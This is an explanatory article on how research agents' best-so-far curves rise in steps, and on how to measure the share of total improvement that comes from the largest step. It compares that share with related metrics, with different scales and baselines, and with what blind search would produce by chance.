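# Does automated AI research advance by single breakthroughs or by sustained gains? Measuring the share of improvement that comes from the largest step

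## What is a best-so-far curve, and what is in dispute about its shape?

Automated AI research means letting AI systems run the experiments that improve other AI systems. A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes, runs and interprets experiments by itself. In the simplest form of this research, the agent changes a program, scores the result and keeps the change if the score improved. A best-so-far curve plots the best score reached up to each point in the search against the number of tries, the hours or the money spent. It never falls, because a failed experiment doesn't change the best score. It stays flat while no new version beats the best one (a plateau) and rises when one does (a step), so it looks like a staircase.

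The dispute is about how the total improvement is divided among the steps in the curve. Some people expect most of it to come from one large step, a rare insight found by chance, while others expect it to come from many small steps, through persistent refinement of what already works.

### One turn of the loop

A very small working example is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees and later headed AI at Tesla. His program has three files that matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. Another holds a complete training script for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human writes. The search then goes like this:

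1. The unchanged script trains a model, and that model's score is the baseline.
2. The agent edits the script, say with a different learning rate or a deeper network. The edited version is a candidate.
3. The candidate trains for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor. Its score is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better.
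4. If the candidate beats the best score so far, the agent keeps the edit and works from there. If not, it goes back to the previous version.
5. The agent tries another edit.

Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run about twelve an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed time lets the agent compare a bigger network fairly with a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training). Karpathy notes the drawback that results are not comparable across different hardware.

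VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. (A "rise" in the curve means an improvement, even when a lower score is better.) Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which found 20 useful changes, so about 97 percent of the experiments left the curve flat. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11 percent faster.

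Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning AI models by automatic trial and error. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments, whereas AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary rules. Either way, the staircase is not new, because any search that keeps track of its best result produces one.

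The rule for keeping changes also affects which steps appear in the curve. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave an agent about ten weeks to redesign an image-recognition network. Before each experiment, the agent read its research log, wrote down a reason for the next idea and changed one thing. If the result beat the current best, the agent committed the change; otherwise it reverted the code and kept only the log entry. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this is greedy hill-climbing, a search that accepts a change only if it improves the result immediately. It discards an idea that would lower the score slightly now but raise it after three further changes. A run of small, safe steps may therefore result as much from the rule as from the agent's choice of ideas.

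### Two runs with the same final score

Two overnight runs of 100 experiments each could both start at 1.000 bits per byte and end at 0.970. In run A, the twelfth candidate lowers the score straight to 0.970, and none of the remaining 88 beats it. In run B, ten candidates spread over the night each lower the score by 0.003. The largest step makes up all of the gain in run A and a tenth of it in run B, a difference that a table of final scores would not show.

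Runs A and B give very different grounds for predicting another month of work. Run B succeeded about once in ten tries, and a forecaster can watch whether the gaps between successes grow. Run A produced only one find, and one night of results isn't enough to tell whether finds of that size turn up once in a hundred tries or once in ten thousand.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this kind of prediction on real agents. They showed forecasters, including strong language models and statistical curve fitters, the first 5 to 20 percent of a run and asked them to predict the rest. Across 47 test tasks, no forecaster did better than simply predicting that the score would stay the same. The curves had long flat stretches, where the language models kept predicting gains that did not occur.

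The shape also bears on how long to run an agent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, and agents only a share λ, the low ones. Money spent on people finds apples at rate r_H, and money spent on agents finds the low ones at a faster rate r_A. The best plan is to spend on agents first, up to the amount

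x = (1/r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H) ],

and then to switch to people, because from there on a person finds more with the next dollar. If agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar, the switch comes when they have picked eight ninths of the apples within their reach.

Using this rule requires seeing that the agent's returns are declining, which is easy only on a curve like B's. On run A, the recent return is zero both at the eleventh experiment, just before the find, and at the fortieth, when stopping would be right. The evaluation group METR (2026) had the same difficulty with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human buy equal improvement. METR estimated the horizon on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Human labour there costs very roughly 2,500 dollars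 per one percent of speedup, and the agents' estimated horizons were between zero and 3,000 dollars. METR warns that the method works best where returns are fairly smooth. Lumpy returns make both the human and agent curves harder to measure.

The curve's shape also matters for whether AI could steadily speed up its own development. Kahn explains that Karpathy's agent does not do this, since it tunes a much smaller model than the one it runs on. But Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use such loops at scale. If their gains look like run B, a laboratory can plan on a regular speedup, whereas gains like run A would come in bursts at unpredictable intervals.

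### One run, many runs, a whole field

A best-so-far curve can have a different shape for a single run, the average of many runs, and the progress of a field over years. Much confusion comes from mixing up these three levels.

The largest body of evidence on the first two comes from ByteDance's Seed team. In *EdgeBench* (2026) they set five language models to work on 134 long tasks, from software engineering to formal mathematics, with three runs of twelve hours for each model on each task. Single curves varied a great deal. Some climbed smoothly, while others sat on a long plateau and then broke upward. The average over all 134 tasks was very smooth, and for every model it followed the same S-shaped formula:

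S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average best score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β measures how sharply the climb is concentrated. The curve fit the data almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.997, where 1 is exact. From the first six and a half hours of data, the team predicted the rest of the twelve hours with a typical error below one point on a 100-point scale.

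A smooth average doesn't show that individual runs improve smoothly. Suppose each of the 134 tasks had one run, and each run made a single jump from 0 to 100 points, each at a different time. The average would climb in 134 steps of about three quarters of a point, and at any time it would equal the percentage of runs that had already jumped. The curve would look smooth even though no run had improved gradually. Runs made of many small steps could produce the same average. The team found that the formula's error shrank steadily as they averaged over more tasks, which is consistent with this explanation. They describe the law as a property of the whole population of tasks, precise only across many of them.

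Averages are still useful for decisions about many runs. When Zhao and colleagues showed a language model the first fifth of all the runs on a task together, it could rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect ordering). That helps someone choosing which tasks to assign more agents to, but not someone watching a single run that has stopped improving.

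A field's best-so-far curve combines the successes of many people and machines. The record time in the nanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, by Cunningham and Shetty's count, and METR calls the past year's progress there fairly regular. Yet Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts jumps within individual runs, because each new generation of agents quickly makes the improvements newly within its reach and then stalls. They give several reasons why the field's curve should look smooth even if every run jumps: new models and better tooling arrive quickly, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and people continually use AI to speed up their own research.

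### Rare insight or persistent refinement

The argument is older than research agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution, in which each invention gives people a place to start on the next. Yudkowsky gave more weight to big leaps, and later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without accumulated human knowledge, including records of human games, and played better than its predecessors.

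Hanson replied in 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that research on innovation finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances, and that one AlphaGo Zero should change that estimate no more than one big earthquake changes the estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed. Two such leaps in a row would be stronger evidence. The two men disagree about the field as a whole, so settling their dispute would not show what a single agent's run looks like.

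*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for refinement in single runs. Zhang and colleagues put 15 language models through the same evolutionary search, in which the model rewrites the best solutions found so far, on eight tasks such as planning a route between cities. The strong models were "local refiners" that improved often and by small amounts, while the weak ones wandered, occasionally making a large gain and then stagnating. Zhang and colleagues call any new best a "breakthrough", however small, but the word usually means a step that is large compared with the total rise. None of the 15 is a leading model today, so the result may not carry over to current agents. Zhang and colleagues also contrast their finding with older evolutionary methods, which typically show rare large leaps and long plateaus, as the insight view would predict.

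The curve records gains in score, while both views are about ideas, and the pattern of gains need not match the pattern of ideas behind them. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. A chart would show one enormous step, though no single insight produced it. Conversely, an agent's steady climb may rest on insights that somebody else had. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun where only the optimizer and its settings may change. It found them very good at tuning and at combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

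For people who build these loops, the disagreement affects which experiment to run next. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a language-model controller that reads the whole history of a search after every round. It can keep tuning the current champion without outside knowledge, add a new mechanism from the literature to it, abandon it and restart from a clean baseline, or stop. Someone who believes in refinement would spend most of the budget on tuning, while someone who believes in rare insights would restart more often and accept long plateaus.

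## How is the share of the largest step calculated?

The calculation needs only the baseline and the new best scores, in the order in which the search found them. Let b_0 be the baseline, b_1 the first score that beats it, and so on up to the final best, b_k. Each step is the difference between one best score and the one before it:

g_i = b_i − b_(i−1)

The share of the largest step is the biggest of these differences divided by the total rise:

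share = max(g_1, ..., g_k) / (b_k − b_0)

Where a lower score is better, as with training time, the subtractions go the other way round.

Suppose an agent starts from a program that scores 50 points out of 100, and its best score rises to 62, 63, 65, 65.5 and then 70. The steps are 12, 1, 2, 0.5 and 4.5 points. The largest step accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained, so its share is 60 percent.

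Since the steps always add up to the total rise, the share can't exceed 100 percent, and it reaches 100 percent only when the run has a single step. With k steps, it can't fall below 1/k, its value when all the steps are equal. This lower limit is higher when there are fewer steps. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote a research agent's code and kept the versions that scored better. One run kept seven rewrites, another kept two, and a third kept four. Whatever the scores, the largest step must make up at least 14 percent of the gain in the first run, 50 percent in the second, and 25 percent in the third.

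### A quantity without a settled name

People who study research agents have no standard name for this share, but evolutionary biologists used the same quantity long before them. Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, simulated populations adapting to a changed environment through a series of substitutions. In each substitution, one favourable mutation spreads until the whole population carries it. He calculated the "proportion of the total increase in fitness" that came from the largest substitution and found that it averaged at least half.

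Probability theorists study a similar quantity, the contribution of the largest term to a sum of random numbers. Nguyen (2018) proved in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* that for long sums of independent draws from a certain heavy-tailed family, this contribution grows as the tail gets heavier, meaning as very large values become less rare. The result doesn't apply directly to the steps of a best-so-far curve, which are not independent draws because each candidate has to beat all the earlier ones.

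Among studies of AI agents, Safdar and Saadeldin come closest to this measure. Under the heading "innovation attribution", they divide their image-recognition network's gain in accuracy among the changes that produced it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, rose by 26.92 percentage points. The first change the agent kept, which added a small processing layer to each block of the network, accounted for 21.41 points, or 79.5 percent of the gain.

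*JANUS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards each experiment in an agent's search by the amount it raises the best result so far. This reward is the same as g_i, and it is zero for every experiment that sets no new best. Dividing the largest reward by the sum of the rewards would give the largest step's share of the total improvement.

### How the rest of the gain is spread

A largest-step share of 60 percent does not show how the other 40 percent was divided among the remaining steps. The simplest addition is the combined share of the two largest steps. In the worked run, these are 12 and 4.5 points, which together make up 16.5 of the 20 points, or 82.5 percent.

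The effective number of steps uses the whole list. Divide every step by the total rise, square the resulting shares, add them up, and take 1 divided by the sum:

effective number of steps = 1 / (p_1² + ... + p_k²), where p_i = g_i / (b_k − b_0)

In the worked run, the shares are 0.6, 0.05, 0.1, 0.025 and 0.225. Their squares add up to about 0.424, and 1/0.424 is about 2.4. The run has five steps but is about as concentrated as a run with 2.4 equal ones. Five equal steps would give 5, and a single step would give 1. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, uses a formula of the same form to estimate the number of independent directions in which an agent changes its code.

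Squaring gives large steps most of the weight, so the largest share partly determines the effective number. If the largest share is s, the effective number must lie between 1/s and 1/s². That range is narrow for a share of 60 percent (1.7 to 2.8) but wide for a share of 20 percent (5 to 25), so the effective number is well worth reporting when the largest share is small. The top-two share is more useful for runs with one dominant step. It is 100 percent for a run with steps of 60 and 40 percent, but 61 percent for a run with one step of 60 percent and forty of 1 percent.

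### Rate, area and time

Papers on research agents report the share of the largest step less often than the rate of new bests, the area under the curve and the time to final best. The area and the time to final best depend on when the new bests came, while the rate depends only on how many there were in a given number of tries. To compare the measures, suppose the worked run lasts 50 tries, with new bests at tries 4, 10, 15, 30 and 45. The table compares it with three other invented runs that also gain 20 points in 50 tries. The second run has the same steps in reverse order, the third has five equal steps at the same tries, and the fourth makes its whole gain at try 15.

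| Run | Largest step | Top two | Effective steps | New bests per try | Area (average gain, points) | Time to final best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked run | 60% | 82.5% | 2.4 | 10% | 14.3 | 0.90 |
| Steps reversed | 60% | 82.5% | 2.4 | 10% | 7.9 | 0.90 |
| Five equal steps | 20% | 40% | 5.0 | 10% | 12.1 | 0.90 |
| One jump | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 2% | 14.4 | 0.30 |

The rate of new bests is the number of steps divided by the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues call it the breakthrough rate, and in their experiments it explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. But a rise of half a point counts as much as a rise of twelve, which is why the first three runs in the table have the same rate. In one published run, described in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and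 colleagues, 2026), a system worked for 23 hours on a program that detects insults in online comments. Over 74 experiment cycles it set 18 new bests and raised the score from 0.903 to 0.982. The rate is 24 percent and the average step is 0.0044. From those figures alone, the largest step could be anything from 6 percent of the gain to nearly all of it.

The area under the curve is the average, over all tries, of the gain achieved so far. Tries before the first improvement contribute zero, and tries after the last one contribute the full gain. *PiFlow* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent system for scientific discovery, recommends this measure because it rewards early success as well as a high final level. That makes it sensible for choosing a model on a fixed budget, and it can change which model is chosen. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve language models on 55 optimization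 tasks with thirty tries each, and on 25 of the tasks the model with the best final score did not have the best area.

The area is a poor measure of concentration, though. Reversing the order of the steps in the worked run nearly halves the area but leaves the largest step's share at 60 percent. The run with a single jump has almost the same area as the worked run, but its share is 100 percent. The area also depends on the size of the total gain. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, its rank correlation with the final improvement was 0.83 on tasks where improvements were plentiful and 0.59 on tasks where they were scarce.

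Areas from different tasks need a common scale before they can be averaged. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) subtracts random selection's area on the same data from each method's area, then divides by the difference between the areas of the best statistical method and random selection. Random selection therefore scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1. A language model that beats the best statistical method scores above 1.

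Time to final best, used in *SelfAI* (2025), is the position of the last new best result divided by the length of the run. It shows how much of the budget the search used after its last improvement, which matters for deciding when to stop. However, it counts a trivial last improvement the same as a large one. Zou and colleagues tested a simple hill-climbing agent modelled on Karpathy's program. On the nine tasks where improvements were plentiful, the agent found its final best, on average, at about the 95th of 100 experiments, but only about 9 percent of its gain came in the second half of the run. Time to final best alone would wrongly suggest that the agent was still making good progress at the end.

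The 9 percent is the late-gain fraction, Zou and colleagues' term for the part of the final gain that arrived after the halfway point. The fraction is 25 percent for the worked run and 65 percent for its reversal. It complements the largest step's share better than time to final best does, because it accounts for the size of the late steps.

All the timing measures also depend on the unit of time. Zou and colleagues count each execution of the task's validation command as one unit of the budget, however long the agent thought beforehand. An agent that thinks for an hour before each experiment would look slower on a curve drawn against hours or money. The share of the largest step is the same whether progress is plotted against validation runs, hours or money, as long as the run covers the same experiments.

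### The scale of the score

Multiplying every score by 100 or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the share, because the constants cancel. Dividing by the range of possible scores, as Zou and colleagues do to compare tasks, doesn't change it either. Taking logarithms of the scores, however, can change the share.

Suppose an agent cuts a training time from 40 minutes to 20, then to 10, 5 and 2.5. The steps are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 minutes, and the first makes up 53 percent of the 37.5 minutes saved. Yet each step halved the time. On a logarithmic scale the four are equal and the largest share is 25 percent. The formula for a score where lower is better becomes

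share = max ln(b_(i−1) / b_i) / ln(b_0 / b_k).

The better scale depends on how improvements combine. If a faster way of multiplying matrices halves the training time whatever the time was before, its effect is a ratio, so it counts the same on a logarithmic scale whenever the agent finds it. The same change would count for more in minutes if the agent found it early. Someone who pays by the minute for one fixed training job may still care about minutes.

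The same choice arises with accuracy, though less obviously. The first change kept in Safdar and Saadeldin's run raised accuracy from 69.67 to 91.08 percent, and the run ended at 96.59 percent. The error rate fell from 30.33 percent to 8.92 and then to 3.41. The first change cut errors by a factor of 3.4, and everything after it cut them by a further factor of 2.6. Its share of the improvement is 79.5 percent measured by accuracy, but 56 percent on a logarithmic scale of errors. It is by far the largest step either way, but the two figures would give readers rather different pictures of the run.

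The choice of scale matters little when the total change is small compared with the score. In Karpathy's overnight run, the score fell by less than 3 percent, so using logarithms would change the share by at most about 3 percent of its value. Any scale that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the number and timing of new bests unchanged. The choice therefore affects the share, the effective number and the area, but not the rate or the time to final best.

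A ceiling on the score is a special case of the same problem. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a team of agents that improved a robot's method for inserting pins. One idea, a way of regularizing what the robot learned from demonstrations, added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate. Later ideas added 0.9 and 1.3 points as success approached 100 percent. Once the robot succeeds 98 times in 100, no idea can add more than two points. Going from 80 to 90 percent and going from 98 to 99 percent both remove half of the remaining failures, but the first counts ten times as much in percentage points. When a score has a known maximum, the share is also worth computing on the logarithm of the remaining failures. A large early step is much better evidence of a breakthrough if it stays dominant on that scale.

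### The starting point

A weak baseline inflates the first step because the first sensible repair brings a large gain. If Safdar and Saadeldin's run had started with the extra layer already in the network, at 91.08 percent, the remaining rise would have been 5.51 points over 22 steps. The largest of those steps was 0.81 points, or 15 percent of that rise. The effective number of steps would have increased from 1.6 to 10.7. The same work by the same agent can therefore be measured as one dominant step or as sustained gains, depending on whether its human supervisors had added an ordinary component beforehand.

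*AutoScientists* (2026) offers a way to recognize such a step. In one test, six agents worked on the same language-model training script without seeing one another's results. Within their first two experiments, five of the six found the same dominant first improvement, which was to halve the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates). When nearly every independent agent makes the same large gain this early, the size of the gain mostly reflects how much room the script left for improvement, rather than a rare insight.

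Some studies offer a second baseline. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the score of the best version rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and a human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same test. The gain is 0.075 from the search's starting score but 0.029 from the human-built agent's score, so about 61 percent of the rise only caught up with existing work. To compute the largest step's share from the higher baseline, one leaves out the steps below 0.749 and counts only the part above 0.749 of the step that crosses it.

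Either baseline is legitimate, but the analyst has to choose one before looking at the steps. Setting the baseline after the largest step to exclude it would make almost any run look gradual.

### What counts as one step

If an agent tests and commits ten edits together, they count as one step, and the largest step's share is 100 percent. The share would be 10 percent if the agent had tested the edits one at a time and each had brought a tenth of the gain. Karpathy's 20 changes each succeeded separately on his small model, but he then applied them all at once to a larger model, whose curve would show a single rise.

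Researchers can also group changes later, when they write up their results. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent changed one thing per experiment, but their summary combines the changes to the learning rate, warm-up and data augmentation in one row worth 2.58 points. The largest single change among them brought 0.77 points. This grouping doesn't affect the largest share, because the first step brought 21.41 points. If the baseline were 91.08 percent, however, the grouping would triple the largest share, to 47 percent of the remaining gain.

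Search programs that work in generations group results automatically. Zhang and colleagues' evolutionary search produces ten new solutions at a time, then checks whether the generation beat the previous best, so two successive improvements within a generation would appear as one improvement.

Any split of the work into ideas is a judgment call. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent added a layer that encodes positions in the image, gaining 0.10 points, and enlarged it in the next experiment, gaining another 0.16. These changes could count as two ideas or as one idea tried twice. The practical solution is to count candidates as the search tested them and to state how many edits a candidate could contain.

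The calculation must also specify which candidates were eligible, because a candidate that breaks a limit on size or training time does not belong on the curve, whatever its score. In the second phase of the same study, on a harder set of photographs, accuracy rose from 81.34 to 83.37 percent through ten kept changes, and the largest made up 38 percent of the gain. But the log also contains an early candidate at 84.11 percent, marked as discarded. A curve drawn from every score in the log would jump to 84.11 and stay there, giving the largest step a share of 100 percent.

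### The length of the run

Every run has a share of 100 percent just after its first step. In the worked run, the share falls to 92 percent at the tenth try, 80 percent at the fifteenth, 77 percent at the thirtieth and 60 percent at the forty-fifth. If the run had stopped at try 40, its recorded share would have been 77 percent. The share rises again only if a new step exceeds the previous largest step by enough to outweigh the growth of the total.

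Short runs therefore tend to look more concentrated than long ones, even when the same agent works on the same task. The three curves that *AutoScientists* compares have 50, 71 and 83 experiments, and the paper cautions that their end points are not a controlled comparison. Cutting all three at the fiftieth experiment would make their shares comparable. In the longest run of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the same cut would remove the last two of seven improvements, which came at steps 63 and 85.

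The largest step's share of the total rise can depend on when the run stops. An agent's run usually stops when time or money runs out, so its total rise is only the rise so far. Orr's simulated populations stopped only when no single further mutation could improve them, so he did not have this problem. An analyst can show how much the result depends on the stopping point by reporting the share at half the budget as well as at the end.

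### Pooling many runs

With many runs, the correct summary is the median of the shares computed for each run. Averaging the curves first and computing one share from the averaged curve gives a wrong answer. In the earlier example of 134 runs with a single jump each, every run has a share of 100 percent, but the averaged curve has a share below 1 percent.

Orr's simulations show a milder version of the same effect. In a typical series, the largest substitution accounted for about half of the total gain or more, but the average sizes of the first, second, third and fourth substitutions differed by less than a factor of two. Averaging by position hid the large substitution because it came early in some series and late in others.

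A few large results can also distort comparisons between agents. Under one of the two language models that Chen and colleagues tried, their system was ahead in most matched pairs of runs before its average score was ahead, because its early wins were narrow and some of its remaining losses were large. Taking the median of the shares prevents a few runs with big numbers from dominating. Shares also avoid the problem of mixed units. Zou and colleagues warn that their average improvement mixes scales, because three of their 18 tasks have no natural worst score. A share is a fraction without units, so shares from those three tasks can be compared with the others.

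Several runs on the same task are not independent evidence, however. If every agent finds the same obvious repair on one task, that task will contribute a large share in every run. Taking the median within each task and then the median across tasks weights all tasks equally.

The share is undefined for runs with no steps, because the formula divides zero by zero. Recording it as 0 percent would make the collection of runs look more gradual than it is, and recording it as 100 percent would make it look more abrupt. Zou and colleagues leave such values undefined, and in their data 19 of 324 runs never beat the baseline. The number of these runs belongs in the report, because an agent that fails on half its tasks and improves steadily on the rest is different from one that always improves steadily.

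A run with only one step has a share of 100 percent by arithmetic, whether the step was a great discovery or a tiny gain in a run that otherwise failed. Leaving these runs out would remove the ones that a believer in single breakthroughs would cite. Suppose that, of ten runs, two have no step, three have one step, and five have at least two steps, with shares of 35, 40, 45, 55 and 70 percent. The median share is 62.5 percent over the eight runs with any gain and 45 percent over the five with at least two steps. A reader needs both medians, the number of runs behind each, and preferably the size of the gain in the one-step runs.

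### A reporting recipe

1. Before looking at the steps, fix the baseline, the scale and the rule for which candidates are eligible. If a strong existing program is available, use it as a second baseline.
2. Say whether the curve shows the score that guided the search or a held-out score, since noise can create steps in the former.
3. Publish the list of new bests with the try, the hour and the cost at which each one came. Anyone can then recompute every measure.
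4. Give the share of the largest step together with the number of steps, the share of the top two and the effective number of steps.
5. Repeat the share on a logarithmic scale if the score changed by a large factor or came near a ceiling.
6. State how many edits one candidate could contain, and how many tries the run had. Cut runs to equal length before comparing them, and give the share at half the budget as well.
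7. For many runs, report the median of the shares and the middle half of their range, with and without the one-step runs, and count the runs that had no step.
8. Set the result beside the share that blind search would produce in the same number of tries.

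## How large a share would blind search produce?

Blind search draws every candidate at random from the same pool and ignores earlier results. Its best score so far also rises in steps, and in a run of 100 tries the largest step typically makes up about half of the total gain. A share of 50 or 60 percent is therefore evidence of a rare insight only if blind search would have produced a much smaller share.

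### How many steps chance produces

Suppose a blind search makes 100 draws, and the first one serves as the baseline. The second draw beats it with probability 1/2, because either of the two is equally likely to be the better one. The third is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of three, so it sets a new best with probability 1/3. In general, the nth draw is a new best with probability 1/n. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives this argument and points out that it holds for any distribution of scores, since a record depends only on which score is larger. (It does assume that no two scores tie.)

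The expected number of new bests is the sum of these probabilities:

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 = H(100) − 1 ≈ 4.2

Here H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which grows slowly. A thousand draws give about 6.5 new bests, and ten thousand give about 8.8.

Wergen's (2012) review of the theory, *Records in stochastic processes*, adds that one draw's chance of setting a record doesn't depend on which earlier draws set one. That makes it possible to calculate how much the number of records varies from run to run. With 100 draws, 1 percent of runs find no new best, 5 percent find exactly one, and about 2 percent find nine or more. Run B in the opening example had ten steps in 100 experiments, which blind search would match in less than 1 percent of runs.

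A good baseline lowers the expected number of new bests, because most draws fall below it. If one candidate in ten can beat the baseline, 100 draws produce an average of about 2.9 new bests, compared with 1.3 if only one in fifty can. Most research agents start from a program that somebody has already tuned, so 4.2 is a high estimate of how many new bests chance alone would produce.

### How large the largest step is

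The number of new bests doesn't depend on how the scores are spread, but the size of the steps does. The simplest case is an exponential tail, where each extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor. Suppose one candidate in ten scores above 60, one in a hundred above 70 and one in a thousand above 80. Then a tenth of the candidates that beat 60 also beat 70, and a tenth of those that beat 70 also beat 80. The size of the next step therefore follows the same exponential distribution whatever the current best is, and the steps are independent of one another.

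The average size of the largest step follows from a comparison with light bulbs. Take k bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential with an average of one year. With k bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/k years on average. The next takes another 1/(k − 1) years, and so on until a single bulb is left, which lasts one more year. The longest lifetime therefore averages H(k) years, while all the lifetimes together average k years. This gives

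average share of the largest step = H(k)/k.

(The average of a ratio is not usually the ratio of the averages, but it is here, because the shares are independent of the total.)

Breaking a stick at k − 1 random points gives the same result. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, recalls that the pieces follow the same law as k exponential quantities divided by their sum, and proves that the largest piece averages H(k)/k of the stick. He credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with a formula from 1929 for the chance that the largest piece exceeds a given share x. When x is at least one half, it reduces to

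P(largest share > x) = k(1 − x)^(k−1).

For smaller x, the formula has further terms, which correct for cases where two or more pieces exceed x.

| Steps | Average share of the largest | Share that chance exceeds in one run in 20 | Draws at which blind search averages this many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 97.5% | 11 |
| 3 | 61% | 87% | 31 |
| 4 | 52% | 77% | 83 |
| 5 | 46% | 68% | 227 |
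| 7 | 37% | 56% | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 29% | 44% | about 34,000 |
| 20 | 18% | 27% | about 740 million |

The worked run in the previous section had five steps, and the largest made up 60 percent of the gain. By chance, the largest of five steps would make up 46 percent on average and more than 60 percent in about one run in eight, so that step is unremarkable. With ten steps, the largest would exceed 60 percent in only about one run in 380.

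H(k)/k is exact for a run that ends at its kth new best, but approximate for a run that ends after a fixed number of tries, because that stopping rule slightly changes the distribution of the steps.

### Ceilings and heavy tails

Some scores have a heavier tail than the exponential, so very high values are less rare. In a power-law tail, a score becomes rarer by a fixed factor each time it doubles, rather than each time it gains a point. Each new best then multiplies the old one instead of adding to it, so the steps tend to grow and a late step is often much larger than the rest. If one draw in ten beats 10, one in a hundred beats 100 and one in a thousand beats 1,000, the largest step averages about 62 percent of the rise, even after a very long series of steps. With a somewhat thinner tail, where doubling the score makes it four times as rare, the largest step averages about 48 percent.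 Under an exponential tail, its share would keep falling towards zero as the series grew longer.

A ceiling on scores also concentrates the gain, but near the start of the run instead of the end. *A Stochastic Record-Value Approach to Global Simulation Optimization* (2024) notes that the usual theory of records assumes any record can be broken, whereas the best possible score in an optimization problem cannot be beaten. Suppose the candidates' scores are spread evenly up to the ceiling. Each new best then removes, on average, half of the remaining distance, so the early steps are usually the large ones. In a long series the largest step again averages 62 percent of the total gain, because the arithmetic is the same as in the power-law case, with the steps in reverse order.

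In both cases, then, H(k)/k understates the share that blind search can produce. The logarithm of a power-law score has an exponential tail, and so does the negative logarithm of the distance to a ceiling when scores are spread evenly below it. H(k)/k therefore applies on those scales. Wergen's conversion, which works for any continuous distribution, replaces each score with −ln of the fraction of draws that would beat it. To estimate that fraction, an analyst needs the scores of failed candidates as well as those of the new bests.

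Rounding matters most near a ceiling. On a test with 200 questions, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, and good candidates soon tie the best score instead of beating it. Wergen finds that rounding sharply cuts the number of new bests when scores have a maximum, but hardly affects it when the score distribution has a heavy tail.

### Random search and shuffled runs

Random search over settings is the form of blind search that engineers use. They pick a range for each setting, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and draw values at random. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared random search with eight other methods on the training script from Karpathy's *autoresearch*. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three independent runs, and all started from 0.991 bits per byte.

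Random search reached 0.9873 on average. TPE, a method that favours settings resembling the successful ones so far, reached 0.9768, nearly four times the gain. More than half of the random candidates ran out of memory and got no useful score, compared with 11 percent of TPE's. But an agent that could only choose values for the same 14 settings did worse than random search, at 0.9904. It used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and its successive candidates were on average only about a twenty-fourth as far apart as those in random search. Freedom to edit the code helped a good deal. With that freedom and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, the agent reached 0.9770, about level with TPE.

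A chance curve can also be built by shuffling the real scores, which requires no assumption about the tail. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, did this for a campaign in which two language-model agents designed systems that detect collisions in dashcam videos. He took the 3,003 experiments that finished after four software bugs were fixed, put their scores in random order 1,000 times and averaged the resulting best-so-far curves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the averaged shuffled curve had reached 0.988 after 50 experiments, and the agents' real curve had reached 0.985. After 500 experiments the figures were 0.994 and 0.990. The agents found good candidates later than they would have in a random order.

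The agents had designed the shuffled candidates, so this result doesn't mean the agents were worse than blind search. Li also drew 172 new configurations at random from the whole space of options and trained each from scratch. The best score for these random configurations after 50 experiments was only 0.965. So the agents found a much better pool of candidates than chance would, although they did not reach the best of that pool especially early.

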